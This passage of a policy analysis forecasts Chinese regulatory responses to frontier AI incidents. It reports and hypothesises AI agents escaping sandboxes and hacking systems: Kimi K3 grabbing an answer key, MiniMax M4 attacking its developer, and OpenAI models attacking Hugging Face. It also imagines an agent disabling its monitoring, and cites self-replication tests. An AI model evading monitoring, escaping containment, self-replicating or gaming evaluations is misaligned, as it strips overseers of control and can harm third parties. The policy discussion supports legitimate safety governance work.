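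The evidence that the incidents changed policy is much weaker. The three rules that a Chinese scandal triggered or sped up all appeared within 80 days of the scandal. By 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's admission, none of the steps taken since by the regulator, TC260 and the planning agency had yet created a binding duty for laboratories to contain the agents they test. The most important project, the mandatory agent standard, grew out of work already under way in the spring.

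Just before the incidents, some agencies were concentrating on other dangers. On 13 July an institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark for large models. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the benchmark would cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 specific risks. Hacking by autonomous agents was not one of the six main subjects. A finished benchmark that tests whether models stay inside a sandbox would be better evidence of a policy change than another general warning.

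American politicians reacted faster. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. This suggests that politicians respond more quickly when the company and the victim are in their own country. It does not show that the United States regulates such incidents better, because the bill was only a proposal.

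The events of 2026 were a weak test of how China responds to scandals, because an American company caused the serious incident and the Chinese one was harmless. ChinaTalk cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that China will take meaningful action only when it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, as happened with climate policy. The slow response to the Hugging Face and Moonshot incidents fits Chan's view, but it would also fit a government that was quietly preparing rules and saw no need to hurry.

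## What the record predicts after a serious frontier AI incident

A serious incident involving a Chinese model might bring a much faster response than the agent escapes of 2026 did. The argument for expecting this has three steps:

1. Chinese regulators issued rules quickly after past scandals.
2. A serious incident involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would resemble those scandals in the ways that made regulators act quickly.
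3. Fast rules would therefore follow the incident.

Past scandals only partly support the first step, because some quickly led to rules and others led to none. The comparison with frontier AI raises further doubts.

### How closely a frontier incident would resemble a past scandal

Wei Zexi's story was easy to understand because millions of people had also used Baidu to look up an illness. A story about a chatbot that encouraged someone to kill themselves would be just as easy to understand, and the family could publish the conversation. But if a model copied itself to a server outside its laboratory, the evidence would be technical logs that the developer controls. Even a public incident may not upset anyone, as when Kimi K3 left its sandbox to find an answer key.

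People could blame a chatbot company much as they blamed Baidu. Blame is harder to assign when criminals download a model, remove its safeguards and use it in an attack, because the developer can blame the criminals. The state also has more to lose by siding against an AI developer than it did in the Baidu case, which concerned medical advertisements. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that China's leaders see AI above all as a way to raise the country's global standing.

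The rules that regulators issued quickly in the past also required little expertise, such as the requirement that Baidu label its advertisements. But a rule for frontier AI would have to specify which dangerous abilities to test for, how to test for them and which results should delay a release.

Officials have been considering these dangers since at least September 2024, when the first version of TC260's safety framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reported that Zheng Nanning, an expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, later warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI.

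Chinese researchers have also developed relevant tests. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes an experiment in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory put AI agents in two situations where copying themselves might seem useful. In one, demand on a system surged, and in the other, the agent's computing resources shrank. The researchers recorded whether each agent recognised a need to act, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and checked that the copy had achieved its aim. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". But regulators have not set pass marks based on experiments like this, so a rule written in eight weeks would probably be vague.

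Another difference is that China is competing with the United States in AI, so a rule that delayed new models might weaken it against a foreign rival in a way that a stricter rule on delivery times did not. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2024 that China's leaders were acutely concerned about falling further behind in AI. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and treats calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Competition does not rule out safety work at home, though. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic path for the two countries.

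In the earlier cases, regulators could also stop the practice that caused the harm. Baidu took down its listings, and app stores stopped offering Toutiao. But nobody can take back a model's weights once other people have copied them, so a fast rule might protect people only from the next model.

### Predictions for four kinds of incident

The table applies the record to four incidents. The percentages are judgements, because the record is too small to calculate them from. A new duty counts only if it goes beyond what agencies were already preparing, such as the mandatory standard on agent security.

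| | A Chinese chatbot visibly harms users | A Chinese model enables a major cyberattack in China | A model escapes control in a Chinese laboratory and the public is not told | An AI disaster happens abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The CAC or its local office | The national computer emergency team, the industry ministry and the police | The company, then any regulator it informs | The foreign ministry and state media |
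| First instrument | Summons and rectification order | Security alert and orders to fix flaws | Private talks or an unannounced inspection | Statements, then warnings to companies and users |
| How soon | Within two weeks (90%) | Within a week (90%) | Impossible to predict | Statements within days (95%); warnings within a month (75%) |
| Draft or final text of a new binding duty | Within six months (60%) | Within a year (50%) | Within a year (15%) | Within a year (30%) |
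| What the duty would cover | Users in crisis, minors and a wider range of chatbots | Tests for hacking ability and limits on access | Containment of agents during tests | The failure seen abroad, in products offered to the public in China |
| Closest precedent | Baidu in 2016 | Warnings about OpenClaw in 2026 | Unannounced security reviews after 2021 | AI companion rules of 2026 |

If dozens of people died, the State Council or the Politburo Standing Committee would probably take over, as they did after the poisoned milk and Changsheng vaccine scandals. The response would then be faster and the punishments heavier than the table suggests.

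### A chatbot harms users in China

After a serious incident, regulators are much more certain to take a fast first step than to write a new rule. Investigators reached Baidu two days after the press took up Wei's story and issued their order a week later. The CAC has clear authority over chatbots and could also threaten to suspend the service involved.

Regulators also need a new rule less than they did in 2016, because China now has rules for AI companions. According to the University of Cologne, these require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave the service. Companies must also do a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a companion service caused the harm, regulators could punish it for breaking these rules and announce a special campaign against similar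 services.

A death linked to a general-purpose chatbot would expose a gap in the companion rules, which cover only services that provide continuous emotional interaction. The CAC would probably extend the duty to respond to users in crisis, and perhaps the parental controls, to chatbots that people use for work or homework. The agency already has most of the wording, so a draft within six months is more likely than not. The economic agencies would still try to soften any clause that had little to do with the death, as happened with the companion rules' limits on training data.

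### A Chinese model enables a major cyberattack

China's security agencies can act without waiting for public anger. They warned about OpenClaw after a technical check found badly configured installations, and a real attack on hospitals or banks would give them much more reason to act. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has already called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He was partly worried about foreign technology. The Straits Times reports that in September he named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

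If the attackers had used a Chinese model, regulators would most likely add a test for hacking ability to the algorithm registry, where companies already file their chatbots. They could also limit the strongest models to approved organisations, as MiniMax did voluntarily with M4. These steps fit the existing system, but TC260 would have to design a test that measures what a model can do as well as what it will say. This could take many months, so the estimated chance of a draft within a year is only 50%.

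A general ban on publishing the weights of powerful models is much less likely, at about 15% within a year. ChinaTalk wrote that a sudden incident could shake China's support for open models, and a major attack might be that kind of incident. But thousands of Chinese companies might depend on those models by then, and officials could delay publication instead of banning it.

The response would also depend on who the victims were. If the attack exposed a police database, censors would probably restrict discussion, as they did after the Shanghai leak of 2022, though agencies could still tighten security privately. If all the victims were abroad, Chinese officials might dispute that a Chinese model was responsible. The chance of a new duty within a year would then fall to perhaps 25%.

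### A hidden escape in a Chinese laboratory

Suppose an agent disables its monitoring during a test and runs for two days on other computers in the same company before engineers stop it. No customer notices. The company has a strong interest in keeping quiet, because disclosure could delay its next release and embarrass officials who have promoted it.

If the company did inform a regulator, the regulator might handle the incident privately, as the CAC did with the two security reviews it finished without an announcement after 2021. Officials might question the engineers, order corrections and perhaps ask TC260 to add a clause to a standard. Outsiders might later see the clause without learning what prompted it. Local officials could also delay reporting the incident to higher levels of government, as officials in Shijiazhuang did when they waited more than five weeks to tell their province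 about Sanlu's milk.

This prediction is the least certain because outsiders can't distinguish secret action from inaction. The 15% estimate therefore covers only published duties. A sudden delay to a model, or an unexplained new question in the filing process, would be weak evidence of secret action.

Such an escape would be harder to hide if the agent reached another organisation. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. If a Chinese agent attacked a foreign company, that company might disclose the attack first, and censors could then control only how the news spread inside China.

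### A disaster abroad

Foreign cases have influenced Chinese rules before, but slowly. The CAC published its draft on AI companions about 14 months after the lawsuit over the death in Florida, and the final rules almost four months later. The attack on Hugging Face led to commentary within days and to several warnings and plans, but had led to no binding duty by 5 December. These two cases suggest that in the first few months after a foreign disaster, China would respond mainly with statements and guidance.

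A foreign disaster can bring faster action when China has the same technology at home. Five days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants. It did not resume them until October 2012. The CAC could similarly stop accepting filings for a type of model while officials investigated. If the disaster killed many people, such a pause would probably come sooner than any new rule. It would have less effect than the nuclear pause, because companies can keep training models without the CAC's approval and China already has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke cites.

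*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to create a communication mechanism for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Thorbecke doubts that a hotline will be enough. Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon, and a channel for reporting incidents is useful only after something has gone wrong.

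### Channels that could replace public anger

Regulators need another source of information if the public never hears about an incident. The most direct is the reporting required by the CAC's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other companies within four. An attack, a software defect or human error counts as an incident if it damages networks, data or services and harms the country, society or the economy.

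This definition covers some failures of AI models. If a chatbot leaked millions of users' conversations, the company would have to report it. If an agent broke into a bank's computer systems, the bank would have to report the damage, even before anyone knew that an AI system was responsible. But if an agent evaded its operators inside a laboratory and damaged nothing important, the company could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report. The measures therefore don't cover the near misses that would be most useful as warnings.

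TC260 published a separate guide to AI emergencies in September 2025. AI Safety in China explains that it covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, including attacks that tamper with a model. Companies judge severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. They then place the incident on one of four levels:

| Level | Description | Example in the guide, as Concordia AI summarises it |
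|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | None given |
| 4 | General | None given |

Under the guide, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, prepare to suspend a service or retrain a model, and notify regulators of significant incidents. But it is a practice guide, not a law, and it does not mention loss of control. Its categories mainly cover attacks that damage a model and harmful information that a model gives out. A company whose own agent carried out an attack would have to interpret these categories broadly to classify the incident.

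China's national emergency plan, which the State Council revised in February 2025, mentions AI security among many other risks. It sets out how government bodies should organise their response to emergencies of all kinds. It could help a city cope with a power cut caused by an AI system, but it does not define when a model's behaviour becomes an emergency. More recent legislation also shows little sign of a special regime for AI. Xinhua reported that legislators amended the Emergency Response Law and 14 other laws in a single decision in November 2026, which suggests technical changes more than a new system.

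The amended Cybersecurity Law is the broadest of these texts. Under Article 20, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" of AI and supports research, training data and computing power. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers. But after an incident, the CAC could cite it as the legal basis for a rule on dangerous models that have little to do with online content.

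Other governments have not solved the reporting problem either. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of a test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents. To learn of a hidden escape, any country would depend heavily on staff willing to speak up. One expert draft of a Chinese AI law would protect whistleblowers, according to an earlier edition of *AI Safety in China* (2025).

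### The debate over a national AI law

A national law could close some of these gaps by placing duties on laboratories before they offer a product to the public. Since the State Council announced its plan for an AI law in 2023, several groups of scholars have written their own versions. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each produced a comprehensive draft of about 30 pages. A group at Nanjing University followed on 9 April 2026 with a 13-page "basic law", according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Caixin reported a fourth draft, from Zhejiang University, that October.

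The Nanjing draft would ban certain uses of AI, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. It would treat others as high-risk, such as those in critical infrastructure, courts, hiring and healthcare. Developers, providers, deployers and users would have different duties, affected people would gain rights, and the state's use of AI would be restricted. Later rules would supply the details. The draft's lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed a basic law accompanied by separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector.

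Supporters of legislation think it would make the existing rules simpler and more consistent. The lead drafters of the two longer proposals made this case in a *Science* article written with experts from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other organisations. They praised China's exemptions for research and open-source models for helping innovation. According to AI Safety in China, they also warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and recommended more caution at the frontier. The involvement of industry experts makes this call for caution harder to dismiss as an outsider's view.

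Two articles in state media made the opposing case in April 2026. One said "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law, and the other called a systematic AI law "not advisable". They argued that legislation would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. This objection is stronger against a detailed 30-page law than against the Nanjing draft, which leaves the parts most likely to change to regulators. But a short law would also do less by itself. It might declare frontier models high-risk and still leave the CAC to decide, months or years later, what a laboratory must test.

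Official statements have become more favourable to legislation. AI Safety in China found no sign of a rush to legislate in the plans for 2025. At the annual parliamentary session in March 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, and in November the planning agency repeated that a comprehensive law was a goal. The agency also wants separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, Caixin reports. But Xinhua's account of the Standing Committee session that ended on 6 November lists ten bills under consideration, none of them an AI law.

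After a serious incident, legislators would therefore have expert drafts to work from but no bill before them. After the milk scandal, by contrast, they could strengthen a food safety bill they had already read twice. The vaccine law shows that they can also pass a new law within a year, but it dealt with one industry whose faults investigators understood. The chance of a national AI law within a year of an incident is about 15%. It would be considerably higher if the State Council had already submitted a bill.

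The leadership's priorities may matter more than any draft rules. If Kyle Chan is right that China will act only once it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, an incident will matter only if it changes what leaders think is at stake inside China. The rules on AI companions are a partial exception because deaths abroad helped prompt them, though they also served the existing domestic priority of protecting children.

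The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that international meetings had made AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though still secondary to faster economic growth. A cyberattack on Chinese hospitals could change that ranking much more easily than another American company's admission of an incident.

### Whether China can afford to wait for a warning

Waiting for an incident before regulating has advantages. Regulators who have seen a failure know what to regulate, whereas the CAC's chatbot draft of April 2023 demanded accuracy that no developer could achieve. A visible incident also weakens companies' objections, as Wei's death did in the dispute over the advertising measures. After an incident, Chinese agencies can suspend an app or summon its managers within days. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to move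 faster before they can "also feel the risks" that worry American companies. If Xu is right, strict rules now would impose costs on companies whose models are not yet dangerous.

That last argument has weakened since Xu made it. By December, MiniMax had found that M4 could escape a sandbox and attack the company's own systems. Waiting also works only if the first serious incident is survivable, people notice it, and they draw the right lesson from it. A hidden escape would go unnoticed. The lesson of the Hugging Face attack was partly lost because state media used it to praise Chinese open models.

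Downloadable weights make waiting even riskier. Suppose a company publishes a model and a security firm discovers a month later that the model can hack into power stations. The company can withdraw its own copy and the CAC can order Chinese websites to remove theirs, but neither can delete copies held by individuals, foreign companies or criminal groups. Someone may also have removed the model's safeguards and published the altered version under another name. Updating the model would not help, because attackers can keep the old version. Defenders would have to repair every vulnerable system before someone exploited it.

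The best models are so large that few people have the computing power to run them, which gives some protection. But computing is getting cheaper, and well-funded attackers are the most likely to cause a disaster. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern among Chinese standard-setters, expressed in TC260's second framework, about the abuse of open-source models. The most important decision about such models comes before they are published, when there may not have been an incident.

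A LessWrong post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues for binding rules before a catastrophe. It recommends that China pass regulation at least as strong as SB 53, a California law that requires leading developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This would make a catastrophe less likely and China's appeals for international cooperation more credible. The post describes the safety and transparency practices of China's frontier companies as worse than those of xAI, the American developer of Grok. It also cites an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results. If the claim is true, a duty to report those results would add little burden for the company.

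China's record supports preparing early more than waiting. In 2016 the advertising regulator could act quickly because it already had draft rules. Agencies could write tests for hacking and self-replication now, decide which results would delay the release of weights, and require laboratories to report near misses confidentially. Some of these measures would be wrong and need revision, as the early deepfake rules did. Agencies could still use the revised tests to stop later releases, but they could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.
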